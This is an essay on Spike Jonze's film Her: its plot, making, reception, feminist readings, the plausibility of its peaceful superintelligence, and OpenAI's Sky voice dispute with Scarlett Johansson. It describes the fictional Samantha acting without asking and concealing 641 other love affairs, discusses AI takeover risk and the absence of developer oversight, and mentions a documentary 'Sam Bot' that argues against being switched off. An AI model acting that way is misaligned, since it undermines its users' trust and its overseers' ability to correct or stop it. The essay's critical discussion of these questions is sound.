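# Her (2013) and the idea of an emotionally intimate AI companion

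## The film: story, making and awards

*Her* is a 2013 American science fiction romance that Spike Jonze wrote, directed and co-produced. Joaquin Phoenix plays Theodore Twombly, a lonely man near the end of a divorce, who falls in love with Samantha, an AI program voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Amy Adams, Rooney Mara and Olivia Wilde play the human women around him. The film won the Academy Award for Best Original Screenplay. It later became a common comparison for talking software, including a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI withdrew in 2024.

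The characters call Samantha an operating system, or OS. She does some of an ordinary operating system's work, such as managing files and email, but the film's many OSes are closer to people sold as products. They talk, have preferences, and change with experience. The nearest present-day term is AI companion, meaning a conversational AI that a person uses for friendship, comfort or romance, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Most current AI companions run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce replies. ChatGPT, which appeared nine years after the film, also runs on one.

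Jonze's screenplay *Her* (2011) places the action in a Los Angeles "slightly in the future" and never names a year. *Spike Jonze’s ‘Her’ a refreshingly original take on a future L.A*, an architecture review in the Los Angeles Times from the time of release, also noted that the year is unspecified and guessed at two or three decades ahead, or the 2030s or 2040s. Many articles nonetheless give the story a date, including a New York Times piece titled *‘Her’ Was Set in 2025. What Did It Get Right About Love?* (2025), but there seems to be no basis for that year in the work itself.

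### Plot

Theodore works for Beautifulhandwrittenletters.com, where he dictates personal letters on behalf of customers and a machine prints them in imitation handwriting. He is good at it, and one couple has relied on him since they met eight years ago. At home he plays video games, puts off signing his divorce papers, and tries anonymous phone sex, which goes badly when the woman asks him to pretend to choke her with a dead cat.

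In a subway station he sees an advertisement for OS ONE, which its maker, Elements Software, describes as "a consciousness" rather than just an operating system. He buys it. The installation program asks whether he is social or anti-social, whether he wants a male or female voice, and how he gets on with his mother. It cuts him off while he is complaining that his mother turns everything back to herself. A young woman's voice says hello. He asks if she has a name, and she picks Samantha after reading a book of 180,000 baby names in two hundredths of a second. When he asks how she works, she says "Intuition", then adds that she derives from the personalities of her programmers but that her ability to grow through experience makes her who she is.

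With Theodore's permission, Samantha goes through his hard drive and keeps 86 of several thousand old work emails. She proofreads his letters and laughs at his jokes. She learns from his email that he has been through a breakup, and when friends propose a blind date, she encourages him until he agrees. One evening, while they watch strangers on a promenade, she admits that she daydreamed about having a body and walking next to him.

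The date begins well. The two get drunk and kiss on an overpass, but then the woman asks whether he is serious about seeing her again. When he hedges, she calls him creepy and goes home. In bed that night he tells Samantha that he may already have felt everything he is ever going to feel. She worries that her own feelings might not be real but "just programming". He tells her that she feels real to him and that he wishes he could touch her. She asks how he would do it, and they have sex by talking. The next morning he warns her that he can't commit to anything, and she points out that she had been talking about what she wanted, not what he wanted.

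Theodore and Samantha become a couple. Theodore confides in Amy, an old friend who has just left her husband and has befriended an OS he left behind. Most of what the film shows about how other people live with OSes comes from their conversation. Amy knows a man whose OS keeps rejecting his advances and a woman who is dating somebody else's OS. Theodore has read that such romances are rare.

His ex-wife, Catherine, is less kind. They meet for lunch so that she can sign the divorce papers, and when he tells her about Samantha, she says it makes her sad that he can't handle real emotions. In her view, he wanted a wife "without the challenges of actually dealing with anything real". Critics have argued over the line since. Film Comment's *Film of the Week* answered her by comparing Theodore to a reader who falls in love with Anna Karenina, who is made only of print, and asked why emotions should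 be worthy only if flesh and blood inspires them. The comparison helps defend Theodore's feelings as real, but it doesn't address Catherine's complaint about effort, because Anna Karenina makes no demands on her readers.

Theodore withdraws from Samantha after the lunch. Samantha thinks the trouble is that she has no body, so she finds a volunteer, Isabella, to act out her side of an evening with him. Isabella wears an earpiece and a tiny camera while Samantha supplies the voice. Theodore goes along with it until he sees Isabella's lip tremble. He stops, she weeps, and he puts her in a cab. On the kerb afterwards, he asks Samantha why she sighs when she doesn't need oxygen, and tells her she is not a person. She says she knows that and hangs up. They make peace after he admits that he used to do the same thing to Catherine, going cold while denying that anything was wrong.

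Theodore and Samantha are then happy for a time. At a picnic on Catalina Island with Theodore's colleague and the colleague's girlfriend, Samantha says she no longer minds not having a body, since a body would tie her to one place and eventually die. The humans laugh uneasily. On a train, she tells Theodore that she chose the best of his letters and sent them to a publisher under his name, without asking him. The publisher wants to print them as a book.

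Samantha then starts to grow distant from Theodore. She introduces him to a new friend at a snowbound cabin, an OS modelled on Alan Watts, a philosopher who died in the 1970s. A group of OSes in Northern California built it from everything Watts wrote. Samantha says she is changing faster now and finds it unsettling. She asks whether Theodore minds if she and Watts talk "post-verbally", and he goes for a walk.

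Some time later his device shows the message "Operating System Not Found", and he runs through the streets in a panic until she calls. She had shut down for an upgrade that she and other OSes wrote, which lets them "move past matter" as the thing they run on. Sitting on the subway steps among people absorbed in their own devices, he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment. She says she is talking to 8,316 others. When he asks whether she is in love with any of them, she says she is in love with 641. She insists that this does not lessen her love for him and that the heart is not a box that fills up. He says she is either his or not his, and she replies that she is both.

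Soon afterwards Samantha tells Theodore that all the OSes are leaving. She compares their life together to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the gaps between the words are almost endless, and she finds herself in those gaps. She says it would be hard to explain where she is going. Theodore dictates a letter to Catherine, this time in his own name, apologising for everything he needed her to be. He takes Amy, whose OS friend has also left, up to the roof of their building, and she rests her head on his shoulder as the sun comes up.

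### Origin and production

Jonze got the idea for the film from a chatbot. In the early 2000s he followed a link to a website where visitors could exchange instant messages with an artificial intelligence. He told Monks Kaufman in *Spike Jonze* (2014), an interview in the magazine Little White Lies, that the program might have been Alicebot, an early chatbot. He asked it why it was so fat, it told him that wasn't very nice, and for about 20 seconds he felt a buzz. In SBS's *Her*, another interview from the film's release, he said the buzz faded because he could soon tell that the program was "parroting things it had heard". He eventually wrote about a similar program that was fully conscious.

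Jonze kept the chatbot idea as a paragraph on his hard drive for years, until he thought of it as a story about a relationship. In the meantime he made *I'm Here* (2010), a short film about two robots in love. As the BFI (2014) recounted, a librarian robot gives his body parts one by one to a partner who keeps breaking hers, until only his head is left in her lap. Jonze told SBS that with the short he was "definitely making notes for this movie". *Her* was the first screenplay he wrote alone. It also drew on his divorce from the director Sofia Coppola about a decade earlier.

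The British actress Samantha Morton played Samantha throughout the shoot, speaking into Phoenix's ear from a soundproof plywood box, four feet by four, while the two avoided seeing each other. (Jonze says it is a coincidence that the character shares her name.) During editing, Jonze decided that what he and Morton had made was not what the character needed, and he recast the role. According to a profile in Time, he first looked for an unknown, or for someone willing to go uncredited, so that audiences wouldn't picture a particular woman, but he eventually chose Scarlett Johansson, who was already world-famous.

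Johansson recorded for about four months in 2013, and Jonze shot new scenes that August. In an NPR interview carried by GBH (2013), he recalled telling her to play someone new to the world who hadn't yet learned her fears and insecurities. He also said that Morton's "DNA" remained in the film, because so much of Phoenix's performance is listening to her. Morton said in 2026 that losing the role hurt and that she would have liked another try with an American accent.

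Jonze's first cut ran more than 150 minutes. The director Steven Soderbergh cut a long version to 90 minutes within a day, which helped Jonze see what he could lose, and the released film runs 126 minutes. Editing also produced the best-known moment of the first sex scene, which is not in the screenplay. The screen goes black for about a minute, leaving only the two voices.

Jonze and his production designer, K.K. Barrett, wanted the film to look unlike the menacing cities of *Blade Runner* and *Minority Report*. Barrett told McCarty Carino, Hughes and Alvarado for *De-teching the future* (2023) that a dystopia presses on its inhabitants from outside, and he wanted nothing outside Theodore to blame. So the designers removed keyboards, lettering on clothes and most advertising, and made the computer monitor look like a picture frame. The cinematographer, Hoyte van Hoytema, left out blue because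 he associated it with science fiction. Shanghai's Pudong district, with its towers and raised walkways, stood in for parts of a denser Los Angeles. Jonze told Monks Kaufman that he chose this look because loneliness hurts more in a place where everything suggests you ought to be happy.

### Reception and awards

*Her* closed the New York Film Festival on October 12, 2013, opened in six American theaters that December and went into wide release on January 10, 2014. According to Mapping Contemporary Cinema's *Her*, the film cost $23 million and grossed $47.4 million worldwide, including $25.6 million domestically.

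Critics liked *Her* much more than the general audience did. On Rotten Tomatoes, 95% of 294 reviews are favourable, and Metacritic's weighted average is 91 out of 100. Cinemagoers polled by CinemaScore gave it a B−. Some reviewers also had reservations, including Mick LaSalle of the San Francisco Chronicle, who thought it more interesting to think about than to watch. Jonze told NPR he was happy that some people found the film romantic and others sad, creepy or hopeful.

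| Award | Result |
|---|---|
| Academy Awards | Won Best Original Screenplay; nominations for Best Picture, Score, Song and Production Design |
| Golden Globes | Won Best Screenplay |
| Writers Guild of America | Won Best Original Screenplay |
| National Board of Review | Won Best Film and Best Director |
| Rome Film Festival | Won Best Actress (Johansson) |

Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha and never appears on screen, won the best actress award at the Rome Film Festival. The Golden Globes ruled her ineligible for the supporting actress award because her performance was voice-only. In June 2025 the New York Times ranked the film 24th on its list of the best movies of the 21st century.

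### A love story, or a man's fantasy?

Jonze repeatedly told interviewers during the awards season that his film was not about computers. In the sharpest exchange, on the BBC's Newsnight in early 2014, the presenter Emily Maitlis called it a film about falling in love with your software. Jonze replied that technology was "the setting" and that the subject was finding intimacy with another person. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know ‘Her’ Is NOT About Technology* reported the interview and called it a little naive to insist that such a film offers no comment on technology. Jonze had been less absolute with NPR a few weeks earlier, saying that the film touches on the way people live now and was his attempt to ask questions about it, but that the longing for intimacy, and the things inside people that get in its way, are as old as people are.

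Much of the screenplay supports his view. Theodore does to Samantha what he did to Catherine, comes to see it, and apologises to Catherine at the end, a story that could be told without a computer. But the romance breaks down over Samantha's 8,316 simultaneous conversations, something no human lover has ever had to confess. So the technology is more than a backdrop, at least in the last third of the film.

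Anna Shechtman argued in Slate's *What's Missing From Her* (2014) that only one of the lovers is a full character, because none of the women has a mind or a sexuality that exists apart from Theodore. Samantha starts to want a body when sex with him becomes possible, and she wants it for him to touch, not for eating or dancing. The black screen then lets viewers project whatever they like onto her.

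Daniel D'Addario replied the same day, in Salon's *Yes, "Her" depicts women one-dimensionally* (2014), that this is the point, because the audience sees the women through the eyes of Theodore, "a solipsistic dope" whose view of them the film doesn't endorse. D'Addario found the blind date, whom Shechtman had called a buzzkill, bracing because she finally told Theodore what was wrong with him.

This works well for the human women. Theodore repeats Catherine's accusation to Amy, half believing it, and his final letter more or less concedes it. It works less well for Samantha, whom the audience knows only through what she says to Theodore and his friends. Women in Theology's *The Film Her* (2014) offers better evidence for her, even though it set out to criticise the film. It finds "the same old sexism" in a story about a man who owns his partner, but grants that Jonze goes to great lengths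 to make Samantha a subject. She names herself, keeps some thoughts private, and loses her temper when Theodore assumes that everything is about him. One could add the picnic on Catalina, where she is glad to have no body. That is hard to reconcile with Shechtman's account of what she wants.

Ownership is the harder problem. In *‘Her’ Is Really More About ‘Him’*, Doyle grants that Samantha is complex enough to pass for a person and argues that this makes matters worse. Theodore has bought her, she does his chores unpaid, and he could delete her. Doyle writes that nobody can freely consent to sex with someone who has that power over them, any more than a prisoner can with a guard. Jonze seems to have anticipated something like this objection, since Amy mentions an OS that turned its owner down. But an OS that can refuse may still not be safe in refusing, and other moments in the film support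 Doyle's argument. Amy's husband moves out and leaves his OS behind with the household goods. When Theodore's four-year-old goddaughter asks Samantha why she lives in a computer, Samantha says, "I have no choice". None of the human characters asks what buying Samantha entitled Theodore to do.

The strongest answer to Doyle is the ending, which shows that the OSes can leave and no owner can stop them. Doyle sees this too, and asks why an audience should cry over it if Samantha had a right to her own life all along. A reviewer for the feminist film journal cléo complained in *No(body) Does it Better* that Jonze stays vague about what Samantha is looking for, and suspected that he could not imagine her agency outside New Age talk of finding oneself. Samantha outgrows Theodore, and then everyone else, for reasons she says she can't put into words he would understand.

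## Is the film's peaceful superintelligence believable?

Samantha starts the film close to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the mental work an adult human can do. The fit isn't exact, since on her first day she reads a book of names in two hundredths of a second, which no human can do, but in conversation she is something like a quick, inexperienced adult. By the end she is a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. She and the other OSes have worked out how to run without matter, which no human engineer knows how to do, and she can't explain to Theodore where she is going. Then they all leave, and the only harm they have done is to break some people's hearts.

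Most films about superintelligent machines end less peacefully than *Her*. The student newspaper Campus Times contrasted it with *Terminator 3* and *The Matrix*, in which the machines are humanity's enemies. The Washington Free Beacon's *‘Her’ Review* placed it between a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to open a glorious chapter for mankind, and one by James Barrat, who expects AI to destroy mankind. According to the review, Jonze suggests that nothing will change and AI will simply leave us, "like everyone else we’ve ever loved".

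Popular Science's *Her Is the Smartest Movie About Artificial Intelligence In Years* made the case for taking this ending seriously when the film was released. It argued that being smart doesn't guarantee malice, and that people who expect machines to enslave or destroy weaker beings are projecting a human trait onto them. In its view, the OSes are more like intellectuals, too busy with ideas to conquer anyone. Quartz's *The movie 'Her' imagined perfect AI companions. We built manipulative ones instead* cites a similar remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, that Silicon Valley imagines a superintelligence as a ruthless capitalist.

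The film's reputation has held up, too. A decade after its release, Sheon Han's essay *Her?* in The Verge presented the film as a better depiction of AI than many newer ones. PopMatters' *Her AI Woman* is more guarded, calling the film "far more influential than predictive" and technologically naive, though it suggests that the naivety might be an asset.

Popular Science's argument counters the assumption that clever machines will be cruel, but it gives no reason to expect them to be gentle. A machine could do a lot of damage without being cruel if people were in the way of its goal.

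### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil, who had joined Google in 2012, reviewed the film as a forecast. *Our personal AI companions of the future* (Kurzweil, 2013), the copy of the review on his own site, is dated January 1, 2013, which is probably a mistake because the film premiered nine months later. Souppouris (2014), in *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029*, reported on the review for The Verge on February 18, 2014, and Child (2014), in *Computer dating*, did so for The Guardian two days later.

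Kurzweil accepts the film's main idea, that an AI will one day be believably human and lovable. He would date some of Theodore's gadgets, including the rude video game character and the pin-sized camera, to around 2020. He would date Samantha to 2029, when he thinks the leap to human-level AI would be reasonably believable.

Kurzweil's first complaint is that Samantha advances too fast. He believes in what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Scientific American summarises as technology advancing at an exponentially increasing rate. By that law, an AI that reaches human level in 2029 should roughly double in capability each year after that. The story seems to cover a year at most, so by the end Samantha should be about twice as capable as she was when Theodore installed her, but she has left the human race behind.

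Samantha admits to Theodore that she is talking with 8,316 others at the same time, which makes his conversation one of 8,317, or about 0.012% of the total. If she started with only his conversation and the number she could hold at once doubled every year, she could hold 8,192 after 13 years, close to the film's figure. A Samantha who went on sale in 2029 would therefore reach that scene in about 2042. To reach it within a year, she would have to double the number every four weeks.

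This shows how far the film is ahead of Kurzweil's schedule, if the number of conversations is a fair measure. That number reflects computing capacity, but it is very weak evidence of intelligence, because a dull program running on enough machines can hold any number of conversations. The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* gives ChatGPT 900 million weekly users as of February 2026. If each used it for one minute a week, it would be holding about 89,000 conversations at any given moment, over ten times as many as Samantha, but that wouldn't make it ten times as intelligent. The company that sells the OSes may have bought more computers. The OSes' joint work, such as recreating Alan Watts and writing their own upgrade, is better evidence of her intelligence.

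The upgrade also weakens Kurzweil's objection somewhat. A yearly doubling is an estimate of how fast the technology improves in general, but in the film the OSes have taken over improving themselves. No one knows how much faster that would be, though thirteen doublings in a year still seems like a lot.

Kurzweil also objects that Samantha has no body, since he thinks giving her one would be technically trivial. Displays worn on the eye could project an image of her onto Theodore's retinas, and other devices could supply touch. (Kurzweil holds patents on such a system.) "If she can have a voice, she can have a body," he writes. If he is right, the painful evening with Isabella was unnecessary. But this objection is more of a problem for the plot than for the idea of a peaceful superintelligence, and by the picnic on Catalina, Samantha no longer wants a body anyway.

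The ending puzzles Ray Kurzweil most. Samantha began as an assistant and a kind of therapist, and Theodore still needs both. By the time she leaves, she could keep him company with a trivial portion of her capacity. The film supports Kurzweil on this point. Samantha talks to 8,316 other people at the same time as Theodore, so he accounts for about 0.012% of her conversations, and leaving him frees up almost nothing. Kurzweil's own forecast has no such parting because he expects people to merge with AI and keep pace with it.

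### Growing apart

The philosopher Troy Jollimore in effect answers that last question, though he isn't writing about Kurzweil. In *This Endless Space between the Words*, Jollimore (2015) thinks Theodore is right to reject Samantha's claim that loving 641 others takes nothing away from him, because lovers care about their relative share of a partner's attention at least as much as the absolute amount. It is therefore little comfort that a tiny fraction of Samantha might equal the whole of a human girlfriend.

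Jollimore also doubts that any such fraction exists. He argues that part of the experience of loving someone is having that one person dominate your mind, which can't happen in a mind that is holding thousands of other conversations. So the separation that Theodore and Samantha face at the end of the film had, in his words, "existed between them all along".

On this view, Kurzweil's question about how much capacity Samantha would need to stay misses the problem, which is that she and Theodore never had much of a relationship. This fits her farewell, in which she talks about the endless gaps between Theodore's words and never mentions being short of capacity. It explains the other departures less convincingly. Amy's OS was a friend, and people don't usually expect friendships to be exclusive, yet it leaves when the others do.

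Jonze's own account of the film also supports the view that the ending was never a forecast. He told Popular Science that he hadn't really set out to avoid the evil robot cliché, and he consulted no computer scientists. According to MTV's *Feeling All the Feels*, he read some Kurzweil but was basically uninterested in the speculative side. On this reading, all the OSes leave together because the story is about losing someone, and it would be odd to criticize a love story for being technically implausible.

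This is a reasonable defence of Jonze, but it doesn't show that the film is a realistic picture of AI. Robin Hanson was arguing with viewers who praise it as one.

### The missing economy

In *Her Isn't Realistic*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias from the film's awards season, the economist Hanson allows that the film may accurately describe how someone might respond to an AI like Samantha, but he finds everything around them absurd. Theodore buys a mind far more powerful than most human ones for a small sum and uses it mainly to chat. He and his friends keep their well-paid jobs, and nobody is afraid. When the OSes go, they refuse to leave copies of themselves behind. Hanson compares this to a world in which children can buy nuclear weapons for a dollar at the drugstore, a few of them use theirs to dig a fun cave, and somebody later mislays all the weapons.

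Samantha already edits the letters Theodore writes for his job and finds them a publisher. She could surely write them as well, for every customer of the company at once, but this doesn't seem to occur to Theodore or his employer.

Real AI is already further into paid work than that, though it is less capable than Samantha. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one measure of this, a benchmark of AI performance on freelance work. It consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, half of which took a human professional more than 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system passed on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, when the benchmark was introduced,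 and 16.1% in July 2026. The top score reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its latest model.

That is about four doublings in 13 months, compared with Kurzweil's one a year. The comparison is rough, because a test score isn't the same thing as capability and the July result came with a larger budget per project than rival models had. The effect on human freelancers has been less dramatic so far. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. So people still have jobs, as they do in the film. But the market is shifting even though the best AI still fails on more than half of the projects, and Samantha would probably fail on few.

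The Jordan News opinion column *America is dangerously lonely* argues that AI will upend relationships long before it remakes the economy, which offers a reply to Hanson. The order of events gives this some support, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022, nearly three years before the best system in the first Remote Labor Index results managed its 2.5%. Some sceptics also underrated the appeal of talk. The novelist Greg Egan, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI Pal That Is Better Than “Her”* (2014), thought that making assistants chatty would waste resources and that most people would find it as irritating as Clippy, Microsoft's animated paperclip.

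But chat came first because those early programs could talk much better than they could work. Samantha can do both from the start, so that explanation doesn't apply to the film.

Hanson and Kurzweil both compare *Her* with Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) and reach opposite verdicts. Kurzweil thought Spielberg had added a single invention to an otherwise unchanged world, and that Jonze had done somewhat better. Hanson preferred Spielberg's film, in which robots take people's jobs and improve only gradually. Kurzweil seems to have focused on the technology, while Hanson focused on its economic effects. Those effects are the better test of whether a society could take in millions of superhuman minds and carry on as before.

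His point about copies can also be taken further than he takes it. The company that made the OSes presumably still has the installation program that produced Samantha, so even if every existing OS left at once, it could start selling new ones the next day.

### Why are the OSes kind?

Michael Khoo, who campaigns against climate disinformation, rewatched the film a decade later and made a similar list in *Five Things the Movie Her Got Wrong, and a Bit Right* (2024). He thinks the film got people's behaviour right but several larger matters wrong. Theodore has no control over Samantha, whereas companies design real chatbots to be subservient. Nobody in the film mentions the energy, land and water that the OSes would use, and Khoo wonders whether Samantha stops at 8,316 conversations because computing power is short. No company appears to be making decisions about the product or charging a subscription,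 so Theodore never has to worry that her maker will withdraw her, as OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in 2026.

Khoo's last point is that nobody in the film discusses "P(doom)", the informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He sees no structural reason why a group of AIs would leave peacefully, since they would at least need to secure an energy supply. This is a better objection to the ending than the killer-robot scenario Popular Science was answering, because it doesn't require malice. The OSes and people would both need electricity, and the OSes would be much better at getting it. Quartz also notes that researchers now warn of AI that might see people as obstacles.

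The film addresses the energy problem in a single line, about an upgrade that lets the OSes move past matter. After that, they presumably need no power stations or computers and have nothing to fight over. But nobody knows how to make such an upgrade, and it comes late in the story. Until then, the OSes run on ordinary machines, read their owners' email and are cleverer than anyone who might want to stop them.

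During that time people are safe because the OSes happen to be kind, so the ending is only as believable as that kindness. Samantha often acts without asking. She sends Theodore's letters to a publisher, and she hides 641 other love affairs from him until he asks. He ends up with a book and a broken heart, and nothing worse, because she wishes him well. An OS that had the same abilities and also acted without asking, but cared less about him, could have done him much more harm.

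The film comes closest to explaining Samantha's kindness on her first day, when she says that she derives from her programmers' personalities and grows through experience. This explains little, because programmers and owners vary, and Samantha herself is unsettled by how fast she is changing. Yet every OS in the story ends up too decent to hurt anybody, whoever bought it and whatever it went through. Jonze could have given a reason, such as a maker that tested each OS before selling it or a way for owners to restrain one, but no scene shows the OSes' developers checking what they have made.

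## Her as a model for products: OpenAI and the Sky voice

*Her* shows almost nothing of how Elements Software built its OSes, but people who build real AI have still taken the film as something to aim for. The best known is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Most of what he admires is in the first half of the story, where Theodore talks to a computer as he would to a person and it gets things done for him.

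### What developers see in the film

In September 2023 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, asked Altman on stage for his favourite film about AI. Altman chose *Her*. According to BGR, he called its idea of a conversational interface "incredibly prophetic" and said it had "certainly more than a little bit inspired us". He added that most films had imagined robots shooting people. The edited version of the talk on Salesforce's site, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, includes the praise but not the remark about inspiration. In that version, Altman also says he wishes Hollywood would find some new ideas about AI.

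Others in the industry shared his taste. For the Fortune article *These movies do the best job of accurately capturing AI's power*, Robison (2023) asked ten AI technologists to name the film with the most accurate or prescient picture of AI. Three chose *Her*, for different reasons, and no other film got more than one vote. Luis Ceze of OctoML admired how natural conversation leads to an emotional connection. A.J. Shankar of Everlaw chose it "not for the dramatic emotional angle" but for the always-on assistant that remembers everything and can read its user's messages. Richard Socher of You.com liked the ending best, because the AIs get a bit bored with people and go off to do their own thing instead of destroying them.

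On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold lifelike spoken conversations. TechCentral reported that it replied without delay and let people interrupt it, both of which had been hard for earlier voice assistants. In *GPT-4o*, a blog post from the same day, Altman called the new voice and video mode the best computer interface he had ever used and wrote that it "feels like AI from the movies". He looked forward to giving it access to users' information and letting it act on their behalf, as Samantha does for Theodore. He also posted the single word "her" on X that day, though the blog post didn't say which movies he meant.

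The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI, traces the comparison back much further. Film Stories' *What OpenAI CEO Sam Altman gets wrong about his favourite film* quotes her as saying that Altman is "deeply obsessed" with *Her* and has cited it throughout the company's history as what to build. She thinks this is because OpenAI's goal, artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI), has no settled definition, so its leaders use popular culture to help define it. OpenAI took no part in the book, according to The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025), and Altman might dispute the word "obsessed", but the rest fits what he told Benioff in public.

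### The Sky affair

The voice in the GPT-4o demonstration had been recorded about a year earlier. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) says that the casting call went out on May 10, 2023, and drew over 400 submissions in less than a week. The casting team picked 14 actors and then narrowed the list further. OpenAI settled on five voices, Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky, and the actors recorded them in San Francisco that June and July.

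Altman first spoke to Scarlett Johansson on September 11, 2023, the same month he praised the film to Benioff. She declined through her agent a week later. On September 25 OpenAI released the five voices in ChatGPT, including Sky, which was available for more than seven months before Johansson objected.

On May 10, 2024, Altman contacted her team again to ask whether she would reconsider. The demonstration went ahead three days later with Sky as the voice. The Star's column *AI's 'Her' era has arrived* (2024) opened by describing an AI that flirts, jokes and wins people over, then said this was the plot of *Her* but might as well be the scene at OpenAI's event. Altman's one-word post encouraged the comparison.

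Johansson hired lawyers, who wrote two letters asking OpenAI exactly how it had made the voice. OpenAI paused Sky on May 19 and published its account of the casting that day, but it added Altman's first approach to Johansson only in an update on May 22. On May 20, Johansson issued a statement calling the voice "eerily similar" to her own (Fortune, 2024). Altman replied that it was never meant to resemble hers and apologised for not communicating better. In *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT*, Jones (2024) reported complaints from people who wanted the voice back.

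Johansson and OpenAI disagree about more than the likeness:

| | Johansson's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The first offer | To be the voice of ChatGPT | To be a sixth voice beside the five it had already cast |
| The second approach | Two days before the demonstration, which went ahead before she and Altman could talk | Three days before, about joining later as an additional voice |
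| The likeness | Even her closest friends could not tell the difference | Sky is a different actress using her natural voice |
| The pause | OpenAI agreed reluctantly, after the lawyers' letters | OpenAI acted out of respect for her concerns |

### Did OpenAI imitate Johansson?

OpenAI has the better evidence on the casting. The Washington Post interviewed people who took part and reviewed documents and recordings for a report that The Spokesman-Review also ran, under the title *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging, charismatic voices, but didn't ask for anyone like Johansson. The actress behind Sky got the job months before Altman approached Johansson. She sounded identical to Sky in her first voice test, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have altered her voice afterwards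 to sound more like Johansson's. The actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Joanne Jang, who led the work on the voices, said Altman was travelling during much of the casting and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, made the decisions.

Jang works for OpenAI, which also paid the agent's client and supplied the documents. But the order of events is well supported, and if OpenAI hired the voice actress before asking Johansson, Johansson's refusal can't be why it hired her.

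NPR had a speech lab at Arizona State University measure how closely Sky's voice resembled Johansson's. According to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT*, the researchers used AI models that rate how similar two voices are to compare Sky, as heard in OpenAI's demonstrations, with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. Her vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nasal passages that shape the sound) was the same length as the one implied by Sky's voice. But the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer to Sky than Johansson was. Sky's voice was slightly higher and less breathy than Johansson's, and more expressive than hers is in the film. Visar Berisha, who led the work, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

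So Johansson's friends weren't imagining things. But 2% of 600 is 12, which means that around a dozen other actresses sounded at least as much like Sky as she did, and nobody accuses OpenAI of copying Keri Russell. A likeness this close could easily come about by chance. Suppose that half of the 400 people who answered the casting call were women, and that one woman in fifty sounds as much like Johansson as Sky does. Then about four of them would have done so without anyone looking for it. (This is very rough, since being close to Sky isn't quite the same as being close to Johansson, and a call for warm voices would attract more of them than usual.)

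The same likeness could equally have come from a casting director who had *Her* in mind. Measuring the voices can't show which explanation is right. That would take evidence of what people at OpenAI said to each other in early 2023, and NPR noted that it was still unknown whether Altman had ever suggested Johansson to the casting team as an inspiration. Murati told NPR that she didn't know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing her with Sky.

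This is why Altman's post did so much damage. He posted it just after showing off a voice that many listeners took for Johansson's, and three days after asking to use hers. Johansson thought he was hinting that the resemblance was deliberate, though the post could also have meant only that people can now talk to computers as Theodore does, which is more or less what he had told Benioff. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Washington Post that the post and the two approaches to Johansson both counted against OpenAI, and that the company would have to explain why it was still contacting her days before the launch if it had never wanted Sky to sound like her. Altman clearly wanted Johansson's voice, but that doesn't show that he settled for a copy, because Sky already existed when he first asked her.

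The casting records also leave a gap because they cover the choice of actress but not the performance. Interconnects pointed out that GPT-4o could produce almost any vocal character and that OpenAI chose one extremely close to Samantha. Sky had been in ChatGPT since 2023, but the quick, teasing manner of the demonstration came with the new model, after Johansson had turned OpenAI down once. OpenAI might have cast the actress without trying to imitate Johansson and still have steered the new model's manner toward the film, or picked Sky over the other four voices because of the film. There is no public evidence either way.

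American courts have sided with famous singers over imitations of their voices before. In the 1980s Ford asked Bette Midler to sing in its advertisements, hired an impersonator when she declined, and lost in the appeals court. Android Authority notes that Tom Waits won a similar case, but that the law varies between states. The head of the Recording Industry Association of America compared Johansson's position to Midler's and thought Johansson might have a strong case. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Ford hired its impersonator after Midler refused. But a trial would have let Johansson's lawyers search OpenAI's emails, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought that even a passing remark about making the voices work as they do in *Her* could have defeated the company's defence.

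Johansson never sued OpenAI over the Sky voice. The Conversation reported that she did, but this seems to be a mistake. In *Why generative AI litigation in Hollywood is ripe for mediated settlement*, Shraga (2026) calls the dispute "the most public AI war that wasn't", since OpenAI shelved the voice and avoided a lawsuit. No court has therefore decided whether Sky was an imitation of Johansson's voice.

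The director Adam Bhala Lough treats it as settled that OpenAI copied Scarlett Johansson's voice. *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) describes his documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. After trying for months to get an interview with Altman, Lough had an engineer in India build an AI imitation of him, the "Sam Bot", and made it the film's main character. The bot tries to talk Lough out of switching it off, for the greater good. Lawyers warned Lough about the legal risk, but he said he felt he had licence to imitate Altman "because he did this to her". That is a doubtful legal argument. Even if OpenAI did copy Johansson, that wouldn't obviously entitle a third person to copy Altman. Lough also set out to make an imitation, and nobody has shown that OpenAI did the same with Sky.

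### "Watch the whole movie"

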